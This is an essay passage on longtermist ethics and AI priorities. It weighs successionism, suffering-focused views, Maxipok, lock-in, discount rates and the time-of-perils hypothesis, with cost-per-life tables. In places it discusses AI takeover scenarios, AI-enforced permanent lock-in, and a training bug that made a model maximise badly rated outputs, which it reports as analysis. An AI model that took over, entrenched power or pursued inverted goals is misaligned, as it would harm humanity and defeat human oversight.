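The belief that AI should replace humanity is now called successionism, and it has a following. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor". AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that utilitarians inside AI companies are a greater danger than the movement's more outspoken members, because their concern for welfare sounds kind. It cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that roughly 10% of people working in AI would accept the end of humanity because they think AI will be morally better than us, and that about another 5% would because they think AI will be fitter to survive.

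These are one researcher's estimates. Much of the essay's other evidence about the companies is marriages, a shared house and links to effective altruism. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction, which seriously weakens its case for treating utilitarianism as an "insider threat" that the government should block.

If AIs can turn resources into happiness far more efficiently than people can, total utilitarianism favours giving them everything. AI Frontiers describes a compromise by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom in which such AIs receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. Even that small share of a future containing 10^14 lives is worth 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. A strict total utilitarian would give the AIs that share too, unless humans could produce nearly as much welfare with it. Anyone who would reserve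 it for humans even if AIs could produce far more welfare with it must care about something besides total welfare.

The essay instead recommends Eigenism, the view that each person should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are to that person. This blocks the argument for replacement, since most people have much closer ties to other humans than to machines. It also weakens the longtermist argument for AI safety, because our ties to people a million years from now are also very weak.

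## Whether the future is worth securing, and how much it could vary

The comparison of human-run and AI-run futures assumed that a human-run one would be good. That assumption holds only if a surviving civilization would do more good than harm on average. The choice between kinds of AI work also depends on how much the possible futures differ in value. If all surviving futures would be equally good, survival is worth securing, but there is no point in trying to improve what follows. If half of them would be wonderful and the other half equally terrible, survival has no value on average, but turning a terrible future into a wonderful one would be worth a great deal.

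### Whether survival would do more good than harm

The main reason for optimism is that people pursue good things on purpose and rarely want suffering for its own sake. Lukas Gloor, who has studied what people should do if their main concern is preventing suffering, accepts that this makes the best futures much more likely than the worst, which would require things to go wrong in very specific ways. He still expects most futures to fall well short of the best. He estimates that a future with close to the maximum possible happiness is about 40 times less likely than one in which civilization spreads through space but produces much less happiness.

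Some trends are encouraging too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* cites improvements in human health and life satisfaction, and the spread of moral concern to more kinds of beings. Future minds may also be capable of more happiness than ours. As MacAskill and Assadi note in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), it is easier to cause a person terrible pain than great joy, but evolution can explain why. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes, but it cannot gain as much in that time. Minds that did not evolve this way might feel joys as intense as our worst pains.

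Pessimists can reply that suffering is often a side effect of something else people want. The meat industry killed at least 10 billion land animals in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020, although few of its customers want animals to suffer. Human lives improved over the same period, so progress for people does not guarantee progress for the animals they control.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes how future technology could cause suffering on a far larger scale than today. A civilization might depend on digital workers that suffer, or run simulations of evolution so detailed that the simulated animals feel pain. It might spread wildlife to other planets, where animals would face the same hunger, disease and predators as on Earth. Some of the suffering might be deliberate. A sadistic or vengeful dictator could use advanced technology to punish people indefinitely, and AI systems in conflict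 could create suffering to pressure their rivals.

Wild animals will probably matter less to the total in the future than they do today. The Sun produces about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and digital minds could use it in places where no animal could live. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) therefore expects digital beings to outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one, even if civilization never leaves the solar system. One commenter on his work with Assadi doubts that many of these beings would have bad lives, because anyone who preferred death could choose it. But farmed animals cannot choose death, and a digital worker could do so only if its owners allowed it.

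If happiness and suffering matter equally, the future is probably worth having, because people who can create good lives on purpose will likely do more good than accidental harm. This conclusion is uncertain because it depends mostly on how future societies treat digital minds, and the closest precedent is how we treat farmed animals.

### Giving more weight to suffering

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views on which reducing suffering, especially intense suffering, matters much more than other goals. On some of these views, happiness can make up for suffering only if there is far more happiness than suffering, while on others no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. People who hold such views worry most about s-risks (suffering risks), or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

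Gloor calls a moral view "downside-focused" if, given the facts, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. In one of his examples, there is a 10% chance that life on Earth continues indefinitely as it is now, and a 10% chance of a future with astronomical suffering. One project would turn the first future into a paradise. Another would cut the chance of the second future from 10% to 9%. If the second future contains a million times as much suffering as the Earth does now, the second project prevents 100,000 times as much expected suffering as the first. Gloor concludes that people who care mainly about suffering should try to prevent the worst futures instead of creating the best ones.

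A future can contain an s-risk and still be very good by other standards. If 99% of people are very happy and 1% suffer greatly, a classical utilitarian will want that future to happen, but someone who gives suffering enough extra weight will not. The table shows how much weight is enough. It assumes that 1% of future lives are miserable and that, before any extra weight, each is as bad as a happy life is good. The third column shows the cost per happy life's worth of value for the $1 billion programme that lowers extinction risk by 1 in 10,000. The fourth shows the same for an equally priced programme that lowers the chance of the misery by 1 in 10,000, preventing 100 million miserable lives in expectation.

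| Weight on suffering | Share of miserable lives above which the future is bad | Extinction programme | Misery programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $0.10 | $10 |
| 10 | 9% | $0.11 | $1 |
| 100 | 1% | Harmful (loses 100 million lives' worth) | $0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Harmful (loses 90 billion lives' worth) | $0.01 |

Gloor guesses that a view becomes downside-focused when it gives extreme suffering at least 100 times the weight of extreme happiness, but he warns that there are no natural units for comparing the two. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill puts the right weight at about 4 to 10 times, after allowing for uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. He suspects that improving good futures deserves more effort than preventing s-risks, partly because many people who work on s-risks have concluded that they cannot tell which actions help.

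A critic complained that Gloor's category groups people who would welcome the end of the world with people who are almost ordinary utilitarians. Gloor replied that the views in the category still recommend similar work on the long-term future. This defence is reasonable for AI, but the views can disagree sharply about extinction.

### Preventing extinction and preventing AI catastrophes

If the future would be bad on average, work to prevent extinction does harm by making that future more likely. Even a slightly negative average would outweigh the benefit to the people alive today whom this work saves.

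The effect is smaller for catastrophes from which humanity would recover. Gloor thinks a global disaster caused by a pandemic or nuclear war has an 80–90% chance of only delaying the settlement of space. The recovered civilization might also have worse values or politics than ours, which gives a pessimist a reason to prevent such disasters. He tentatively concludes that preventing them is still unpromising for downside-focused people, and possibly harmful.

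He does not think such people should try to make extinction more likely. They could be wrong about ethics, most other people want humanity to survive, and people with different values achieve more by cooperating than working against each other.

AI is different because it could settle space itself after taking control. Suppose that a typical life in a human-run future would be a tenth as bad as a good life is good, and a typical life in an AI-run future would be half as bad. Lowering the chance of an AI takeover by 1 in 10,000 then prevents harm equal to the loss of 4 billion good lives (10 billion × 0.4), at a cost of 25 cents each. A pessimist therefore still has reason to prevent AI outcomes that cause great suffering, but not to prevent every takeover, since a pessimist would prefer machines that feel nothing to a human future full of misery.

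Work on alignment could also backfire. An AI indifferent to suffering would cause it only as a means to something else, but an AI with almost the right values would care about suffering, and a small error could make it do the opposite of what its designers wanted. For example, OpenAI once meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated badly, but a bug made the model produce as many of them as possible. Alignment could also give a cruel ruler a more obedient tool. For these reasons, the Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks. But Gloor thinks such work is neutral or slightly good by default, and very good if researchers take care to avoid the worst failures.

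Both recommend narrower technical work. The Center on Long-Term Risk funds research on why AI systems might fail to cooperate, since conflicts between them could cause suffering even if none of them had that as a goal. Gloor advises against trying to give early AI systems a complete set of human values. He would first build systems that people can correct, and use the extra time to look for mistakes.

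### Maximizing the chance of an acceptable outcome

Even if the future is good on average, preventing existential catastrophe may not be the only way to make it better. Bostrom suggested that people who want to do as much good as possible should maximize the chance of an "OK outcome", which he defined as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule Maxipok.

MacAskill and Assadi object that following Maxipok can make the future worse. In their example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable. If surviving without this government is worth 100, refusing to create it has an expected value of 99, and creating it has an expected value of 95. Following Maxipok would still mean creating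 it, because that lowers the risk of extinction.

They divide the effect of any action into two parts:

total effect = (change in chance of survival × original value if we survive) + (new chance of survival × change in value if we survive)

For the world government, this is (1% × 100) + (100% × −5) = −4. By the same formula, a small side effect could cancel the benefit of the extinction programme. If the chance of survival is 80%, a programme that raises it by 1 in 10,000 does more harm than good if it also lowers the value of surviving futures by more than 1 in 8,000. A safety project that put powerful AI under the control of a few people might easily do that.

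Maxipok would be a good rule if nearly all likely futures were either close to the best or close to worthless, and nothing we did could produce one in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it.

One argument is that any reasonably good civilization will eventually discover what is valuable and pursue it. People's selfish wants are easier to satisfy than their moral aims, so a very rich society might spend almost all its resources on moral aims. But those aims could be mistaken. For example, people might fill the galaxy with temples to a god who does not exist. An immortal dictator could also learn what is good and ignore it, or avoid hearing the arguments for it.

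Another argument for Maxipok is that value has an upper limit, which any pleasant and stable civilization would nearly reach. This limit would have to be low enough for most futures to approach it but high enough to leave much to gain. There is also no plausible limit on how bad things can get. Civilization could reach about 10^22 star systems. If a happy society in one of them were close to the upper limit, a future that filled all of them with misery would be about 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Survival would then be bad on average if such a future had more than a 1-in-10^22 chance of happening. The argument can therefore become an argument against preventing extinction.

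A third possibility is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than any ordinary use, so that every other future is nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But few people would give up ten years as good as their best moments for three days of the greatest possible bliss followed by a neutral life.

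Even if the best uses of resources are that much better, different groups may control different parts of space. If one group uses a third of all resources in the best way and the others waste theirs, the future has a third of its possible value. Increasing that group's share would improve the future without preventing any existential catastrophe. This is the best argument against Dichotomy because it works even if each group does either extremely well or extremely badly.

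One commenter replied that the successes and failures of many groups will average out, making the total hard to change. That would be true if each group chose independently, but much less so if they all relied on AI systems with similar values, since changing those values would affect every group at once.

### Lock-in

Improving the future in this way is worthwhile only if the improvement lasts. Lock-in occurs when values, institutions or a distribution of power becomes fixed for a very long time. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in is at least as likely as extinction this century.

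AI could enforce a constitution permanently because, unlike human officials, who die and change their minds, an AI system can copy itself, store backups and compare its current goals with an earlier version. Space could also be divided permanently if each group could defend its star systems against much stronger attackers, which the distances between stars might make possible. Earlier events would matter if they determined who was in charge when lock-in happened. For example, a dictator who expected to rule for only ten years could use that time to stay in power for another twenty, and then use AI to rule permanently.

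The philosopher Andreas Mogensen questioned this in the 2025 *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. He pointed out that extinction is permanent, but the effects of changing values or institutions may fade. He guessed that extinction is at least as likely this century as lock-in, while MacAskill thought lock-in quite a bit more likely. Neither had data, but if AI can preserve its own goals, the reason past changes faded no longer applies.

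If only extinction had lasting effects, the usual AI safety agenda would not follow either. MacAskill and Assadi note that a civilization run by AI would still have begun with humans. Someone who wanted only for a civilization that began with humans to survive would have no reason to prevent an AI takeover, unless the takeover would destroy the AI too.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays use a simple model to compare the two kinds of work:

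value of the future = chance of surviving × value if we survive

"Surviving" means avoiding a catastrophe that makes the future nearly worthless, such as extinction or a takeover by AI whose goals have no value. MacAskill calls the value of the future if we survive "flourishing", and measures it as a fraction of the value of the best future we could feasibly reach.

His illustrative figures are an 80% chance of surviving and a flourishing value of 10%, which together give the future 8% of its possible value. Removing all risk would add 2 percentage points (20% × 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 percentage points (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much. Raising the flourishing value from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as removing all the risk.

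The ratio changes a great deal with the inputs. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives a range from 1.9, with a 65% chance of surviving and a flourishing value of 50%, to 9,801, with values of 99% and 1%. The ratio also depends on what counts as the best feasible future. If that future were twice as good as MacAskill assumed, his 10% would become 5% and the ratio would rise from 36 to 76, although nobody could do any more good than before. The ratio measures how much room there is for improvement, not how much improvement a dollar buys.

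With MacAskill's figures, a $1 billion programme to improve surviving futures would match the extinction programme if it raised flourishing from 10% to 10.00125%. There is no evidence of how much money this increase would take, although it looks easy to achieve.

The model also assumes that the world we save is an average one. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a flourishing value of 19%, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and a value of 1%. The average value is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the expected value of the world they saved is only 1.9%.

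This could even make the expected value of a saved world negative. If badly run worlds had a value of −2%, the average would still be 8.5%, but the expected value of a saved world would be about −1%. A person could be optimistic about the future on average and still do harm by preventing extinction. Forethought also mentions an opposite effect. If intelligence turns out to need very little processing power, AI would be more dangerous, but the same computers could also support more good lives. It is unclear which effect is larger.

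### Objections to looking beyond existential risk

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also writes for Forethought, objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that MacAskill and Assadi had attacked too strong a version of Maxipok. Bostrom had offered it as a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Cotton-Barratt also suggested that most lasting changes for the worse would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it would otherwise be. If so, they would count as existential catastrophes, and following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them.

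Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Forethought counts a future as nearly worthless only if its value is between -0.1% and 0.1% of the best feasible value. If a dictatorship reduced the future from 50% of its possible value to 4%, Cotton-Barratt would call it an existential catastrophe and Forethought would call it a failure to flourish. Both would want to prevent it. The definition matters less than whether there are many lasting changes of intermediate size. Cotton-Barratt accepts that dividing space between good and bad civilizations would be such a change.

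A Forum user, jackva, argued that the debate has little practical use because few projects clearly do only one of the two kinds of work. The argument holds for much AI safety research. MacAskill himself says that AI safety is mostly about who guides the future, since an AI that took control would still settle space. The argument is weaker for decisions about the legal rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems.

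Others doubt that work on flourishing is as neglected as MacAskill thinks. He argues that existential risk will attract far more money as the danger becomes obvious, because people do not want to die, while few care about moral mistakes thousands of years from now. Rohin Shah replied that people often fail to act on dangers they can foresee, and that they spend more on their local sports teams than on research into ageing, which kills most people. In the symposium, Tyler John, who advises philanthropists, called attempts to steer the long-term future "longterm power grabs" by people with particular values. He admitted that this description was cynical, but it suggests that such work will meet opposition once powerful people notice it.

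MacAskill responds to the worry about power by proposing that we aim for what he calls viatopia, a state in which existential risk is low, many moral views can thrive, and people make major decisions after careful thought. This is more modest than imposing a particular utopia, but it is not neutral, because a government that wants its ideology to last forever would have to give up that goal.

He admits that the weakest part of the case for working on flourishing is whether anyone can make progress on it. His main reply is that AI safety also looked hopeless a decade ago, and that he was wrong to doubt it. But people mostly remember the early fields that succeeded, so this example is weak evidence about new ones.

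### Which AI work to do

The table shows how the agenda claim changes with the answers to these questions.

| Kind of work | Futures are near-best or near-worthless | Futures are good on average but vary widely | Suffering has priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Top priority | High priority, but not enough on its own | Mixed, because near misses could be terrible |
| AI character (the values and personality developers give AI) | Useful for preventing takeover | High priority | High priority, especially to prevent cruelty and spite |
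| Preventing extreme concentration of power | Important if a dictatorship would be nearly worthless | High priority | High priority, because rulers may be cruel |
| Treatment of digital minds | Important only if mistreatment would ruin the future | High priority | High priority |
| Worst-case prevention | Low priority | Depends on how likely the worst cases are | Top priority |

Work on AI character and on concentration of power is the safest choice for a donor who is unsure about these questions, since it can reduce the risk of takeover and improve the future that follows. Helping digital minds without causing other problems is harder. Giving them rights could protect them from abuse, but if those rights included the vote, they might soon outnumber human voters and take control peacefully.

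How soon advanced AI arrives also affects the choice. Forethought thinks neglected work on flourishing looks better if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away, because new fields take time to produce results. If it arrives in 2027, people will have little time to influence anything beyond the decisions companies and governments are already making, such as how AI systems behave and who can give them orders. Rules for distant star systems could wait, provided nobody claims those systems first.

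## Discounting and how long the future lasts

The figure of a hundred trillion future lives equals 100 million births a year for a million years. Anyone who uses it assumes that the last person born in that time should count as much as someone alive today, and that humanity has a real chance of lasting very long. Someone who rejects either assumption can believe that future people matter, expect their lives to be good, and still value the future at only a few billion lives.

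### Three reasons to count later benefits for less

Economists compare benefits at different dates with a social discount rate, the yearly rate at which a benefit loses weight as it moves further into the future. The standard formula builds on work by the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

discount rate = δ + (η × g)

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If people in 2100 are much richer than we are, $100 will benefit them less than it benefits us. That is a reason to discount future money but not future lives or happiness, so economic growth does not justify discounting the hundred trillion.

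The remaining term, δ, is a discount on welfare itself. Economists use it to reflect both pure time preference, which counts welfare for less merely because it comes later, and the chance that nobody will be there to enjoy that welfare. Mogensen's *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* describes a dispute about climate policy in which William Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% a year, while Nicholas Stern rejected pure time preference and used 0.1%, solely to allow for human extinction.

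Growth and survival are empirical questions, while pure time preference is an ethical one. The value of η is harder to classify. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek treat it as a measurable fact about how much people gain from extra consumption, but Nordhaus used it to express an aversion to inequality between generations. Beard and Kaczmarek also note that the allowance for extinction should cover only background risk that the choice at hand does not affect. Otherwise, a programme to prevent extinction would look less valuable because of the very danger it removes.

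### Whether later welfare matters less

Most moral philosophers reject pure time preference. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible", and John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, rejected it too. Simon Caney argues that when a person lives makes them neither more deserving nor less needy. Pure time preference also has extreme results over long periods, even at low rates. At 1% a year, one death today outweighs 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now. The same rate would reverse Greaves and colleagues' verdict that we should save two people from torture rather than one person ninety years earlier, because it would divide the weight of the later pair by about 2.4.

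One argument against a zero rate is that it demands too much saving. Beard and Kaczmarek imagine someone who does not care when benefits arrive and whose unspent resources keep growing. This person would always invest, never consume, and live in poverty. The book chapter *Positive Social Time Preference* similarly argues that a zero rate, taken literally, has absurd or extremely radical implications. This argument is weaker than it looks because, in Ramsey's theory, extra consumption is worth less to richer descendants, which alone makes it a mistake to save everything. Some economists want governments to use the rate that people reveal when they save and borrow, but that rate would disadvantage future people, who take no part in today's markets.

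Partiality is a better reason for discounting. Mogensen cares more about his wife than about strangers, but does not think strangers have a lower moral status. Similarly, humanity may care more about the next generation, who are its children, than about remote descendants. Derek Parfit objected that such ties do not excuse inflicting grave harm and would not support a constant discount rate. Mogensen answers the first objection with the example of a runaway trolley. It may be permissible to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but the reasons against doing so are much stronger if the one is your own child.

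Parfit's other objection matters more for existential risk, because the far future counts for almost nothing only if the discount keeps compounding. People may care less about their great-grandchildren than about their children, but it is hard to see why their concern should keep falling by the same percentage forever. If their concern levelled off at 1% of its present strength, the future would still be immensely valuable, as Bernard points out in *Charting the precipice* (2023).

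Beard and Kaczmarek add that fairness is a reason to give less weight to people who are better off, as future people probably will be. Parfit replied that some future people will be badly off. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that rich people living at the same time could help them with much less sacrifice than we could. The fairness argument is a good reason not to make ourselves poorer for the sake of rich descendants, but not obviously a reason to care less whether those descendants exist. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that time preference probably does not weaken the case for reducing existential risk.

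### What a constant rate does to the programme

With 100 million births a year and a constant annual discount rate d, the discounted number of future lives is 100 million ÷ d. A rate of 1% gives 10 billion, about as many as the number of people now alive, and 0.1% gives 100 billion. The table shows the cost per life of the billion-dollar extinction programme, counting both these future lives and the eight billion people now alive. The last column covers the steering programme, which improves future lives instead of making them more likely.

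| Yearly discount rate | Future lives, after discounting | Extinction programme, cost per life | Compared with nets at $5,000 | Steering programme, cost per life's worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 6.7 billion | $680 | 7 times better | $3,000 |
| 1% | 10 billion | $560 | 9 times better | $2,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 billion | $93 | 54 times better | $200 |
| 0.01% | 1 trillion | $10 | 500 times better | $20 |
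| 0 | 100 trillion | $0.10 | 50,000 times better | $0.20 |

At a 1% annual discount rate, half of the discounted total comes from the next 70 years, and all the people born more than a thousand years from now add less than half a million lives to it. A ninefold advantage over malaria nets is too small to support the overriding-priority claim. The best-donation claim also becomes fragile, because if $1 billion cuts the risk by only 1 in 100,000, as in Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, saving a life costs $5,600, slightly more than with nets. Discounting reduces the value of steering more than the value of preventing extinction, because all of steering's benefits lie in the future.

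Discounting barely reduces the weight of a danger that is only a few years away. At 1% a year, deaths in five years count for 5% less than deaths today, while deaths in fifty years count for 39% less. If only present people matter, the five-year discount raises the programme's cost per life from $1,250 to about $1,310. The public-spending claim therefore holds at any ordinary rate of time preference, provided the danger from AI is close.

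### Why a higher risk can make prevention less valuable

A constant risk of extinction shrinks the future in the same way as a constant discount rate, but needs no ethical premise. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses this fact against people who think that extinction is likely and that preventing it is therefore enormously valuable. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If we survive this century, we can expect 1/r centuries in total, including this one, so survival now is worth v/r. Work that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r. Its value is

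(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains the same amount whether the risk is high or low. At 20% a century, survival is worth five centuries, and cutting the risk to 18% gains a tenth of a century. At 2%, survival is worth fifty centuries, but the cut raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. With 10 billion births per century, that is a billion lives.

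Survival is worth fewer lives when the risk per century is higher, so the $1 billion programme, which lowers the risk by a fixed amount, is worth less too. At a risk of 1% a century, survival is worth a trillion lives and the programme costs $10 per life saved. At 20%, survival is worth only 50 billion lives and the programme costs $200 per life, which is still 25 times better than malaria nets. If the programme lowers the risk by only 1 in 100,000, the cautious estimate, the cost at 20% rises to $2,000 per life, only 2.5 times better than nets. Thorstad's argument seriously weakens the claim that AI safety is an overriding priority, but does much less to weaken the claim that it is the best use of a donation. It doesn't affect the case for public spending that is worth its cost for the protection it gives people now alive.

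Thorstad shows how much this can matter by reworking a published estimate of the cost-effectiveness of biosecurity spending. On its most favourable assumptions, the estimate put the cost of saving a year of life at between 13 cents and $5. Including a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes raises the cost to between $50 and $200. It rises to between $250 and $1,000 if we also assume that the spending lowers the risk only in this century, and not in every later one. Thorstad's benchmark for good global health charities is about $100.

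If the risk is 20% a century, permanently cutting it by a tenth, to 18%, would add only five-ninths of the value of one century. A high background risk also weakens the case for delay. If other dangers carry a risk of 20% a century instead of 0.01% a year, the delay that the total view favors at a starting AI risk of 20% falls from 53 years to about 22.

### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is the best way to combine a high present risk with an enormous value for survival. According to this hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive the present period. The hypothesis's effect depends on how long the danger lasts and how low the risk falls afterwards. The table gives the programme's cost per life under Thorstad's formula, assuming a risk of 20% per century until the danger passes.

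| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| 2 centuries | $12 | $1.25 | $0.12 |
| 10 centuries | $56 | $7 | $0.74 |
| 50 centuries | $200 | $200 | $190 |

The original cost of ten cents per life holds only if the period of high risk ends this century and the risk then falls to about 0.01% per century, a two-thousandth of its present level. If the period of high risk lasts fifty centuries, the level of risk afterwards hardly affects the cost, because humanity has only about a 1-in-70,000 chance of surviving that long.

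In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts three arguments for expecting such a fall. One is that humanity will become wiser, but he replies that even a perfectly united world would not care enough. If a country with 5% of the world's population came to care about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, which is far short of the change required. Another argument is that settling space would protect us. It would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Toby Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. It would probably not help against a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth, which could also overpower a few colonists on Mars.

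Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and survival is worth more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this can eventually drive the risk towards zero. But in the model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the risks from AI and engineered pandemics come mostly from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety. In practice, each country suffers only part of the harm from a global catastrophe and would prefer others to pay to prevent it.

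### Whether AI could end the danger

These doubts do not address the most important argument, which appeals to AI. *High risk, low reward* sets that argument aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions about AI to cover in one paper. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) concluded only that arguments that do not appeal to AI are too weak.

*Duration of the time of perils* quotes Carl Shulman, who thinks that the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. He argues that cheap detection and sterilization could stop engineered diseases, AI under human control could block hostile AI, and AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* adds that a war or pandemic can happen in any century, whereas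 the main danger from AI comes from the first superhuman one. If that AI does not destroy us, any later hostile AI will face an opponent with a head start.

Bernard, writing for Rethink Priorities, lists 18 premises that the AI version of the hypothesis may need in order to make existential risk overwhelmingly important. Some concern the present danger, the quality of the future, or morality. Those about lasting safety include:

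- aligned AI can solve the other existential risks;
- it can stop misaligned AI;
- it stays aligned indefinitely;
- bad actors never control it;
- no unknown danger appears.

He finds the last of these the least plausible. He is also especially unsure that AI could drastically reduce the other risks and stay aligned almost forever.

If each of the 18 premises had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true would be 0.00038%. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%. Bernard offers these numbers only as illustrations, and they are probably too low. The premises tend to be true together. For example, an AI able to stop every engineered pandemic could probably also stop a rival AI. Some premises, such as good lives for digital minds, are needed only for the largest estimates of the future's value. The premise that people will be able to build AI systems that plan and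 act strategically also looks much more likely to be true than it did in 2023.

More seriously, permanent safety may require permanent control. An AI police force that could prevent every dangerous use of technology for a billion years could also keep a bad government in power for that long. The time of perils could then end in lock-in, and the value of reaching safety would depend on whose rules the AI enforced. For the agenda claim, this is a further reason to work on AI character and concentration of power.

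### Which assumptions matter most

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, written by Muñoz Morán for Rethink Priorities, compares 20 scenarios that combine four paths for extinction risk with five for the value of each future year. In one set of results, an action removes 1/10,000 of the risk for five years. If risk and value both stay constant, the action is worth about four hours of the world as it is today. If risk is high now but falls later (a "time of perils"), it is worth about three days. If value also grows with the cube of time, as it might if civilization spread through space in all directions, it is worth about 55,000 years.

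Neither assumption has nearly as much effect alone. With constant risk, cubic growth raises the value only to about four months, because civilization probably ends before growth gets very far. With constant value, a time of perils makes the action about 18 times as valuable, compared with about 160,000 times if growth is cubic. Adding a second dangerous period later lowers the value by only about a fifth. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* concludes that risk reduction has vast value only in certain scenarios, each of which depends on many assumptions.

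The value of an action also depends on how long it keeps the risk down. In the time of perils scenario with constant value, an effect that lasts 50 years is worth ten times as much as one that lasts five. Extending the effect from 50 to 500 years only slightly more than doubles the value, since most of the danger has passed by then. Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions lower the risk for more than 50 years.

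An AI safety measure that will be out of date by 2032 can still be very valuable if most of the danger comes before then. In one of his examples, the risk is 20% over the next hundred years and 0.01% a year afterwards, and the world can last at most 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth 28.6 years of today's world. If the whole 20% fell within those five years, halving it would be worth about 600 years.

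### Being unsure how long the danger will last

Even a chance that the danger will pass makes the expected future much longer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk stays at 20% a century forever and a 50% chance that it drops to 0.01% after this century. The future would last about five centuries on average in the first case and 10,000 in the second, so its expected length is about 5,000 centuries. Averaging the later risks first would give about 10% a century and a future of only ten centuries. Shulman makes this point by citing the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that the lowest plausible discount rate dominates over long periods. Even a 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% would lower the programme's cost per life from $200 to about $9.50.

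A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* pointed out that this reasoning can lead to the mistake of valuing safety work by the average length of the future. Suppose half of all possible worlds are dangerous forever and the other half are always safe. The expected future is still very long, but almost all the catastrophes that safety work prevents are in the dangerous worlds, where preventing one gains only about five centuries. The programme then costs $200 per life, rather than the 20 cents suggested by the average length of the future. The value of safety work therefore depends on the chance that a world that needed saving becomes safe afterwards.

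AI safety work has an advantage here over, for example, nuclear disarmament. If researchers solve alignment, they avert a catastrophe and also gain a tool that might prevent later ones. Emergency measures that only stop one dangerous system lack this second benefit, unless they buy time for alignment research.

The estimate of a hundred trillion lives already allows for much doubt, since it can rest on a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years. If existential risk were constant, it would have to be below one in a million per century to give even that chance, which is hard to believe for anyone who puts the present risk at 20%. A 1-in-1,000 chance that humanity eventually becomes almost perfectly safe is much easier to accept. Thorstad grants that on many assumptions even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils would make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable.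 The case for giving it overriding priority would then depend almost entirely on an outcome that will probably never happen.

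## Small probabilities and attitudes to risk

A $10,000 gift pays for a hundred-thousandth of the billion-dollar programme. If every dollar reduces the risk equally, the gift has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing human extinction, and a career worth $10 million to the field has a one-in-a-million chance. In expectation, the gift saves eight people now alive and 100,000 future people, compared with two people if the same money were spent on malaria nets, but the gift will almost certainly save nobody.

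The gift's chance of securing a vast future is smaller still. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years, and that chance is independent of whether the gift succeeds, the gift has a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing such a future, which accounts for nearly all its expected value. Contractualists refuse to add up small claims across many people. Other critics accept adding them up but do not think probabilities this small should decide what we do.

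### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently large good is better than a certain modest good. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, gives an exact version. Take any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value v. Fanaticism holds that there is some finite value V large enough that

a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain

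Anyone who maximizes expected value and puts no upper limit on value has to agree, because ε × V is greater than v whenever V is greater than v ÷ ε. In one of Wilkinson's cases, $2,000 can either prevent one malaria death for certain or fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter, which might run blissful minds forever. A person who maximizes expected value in this way should fund the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

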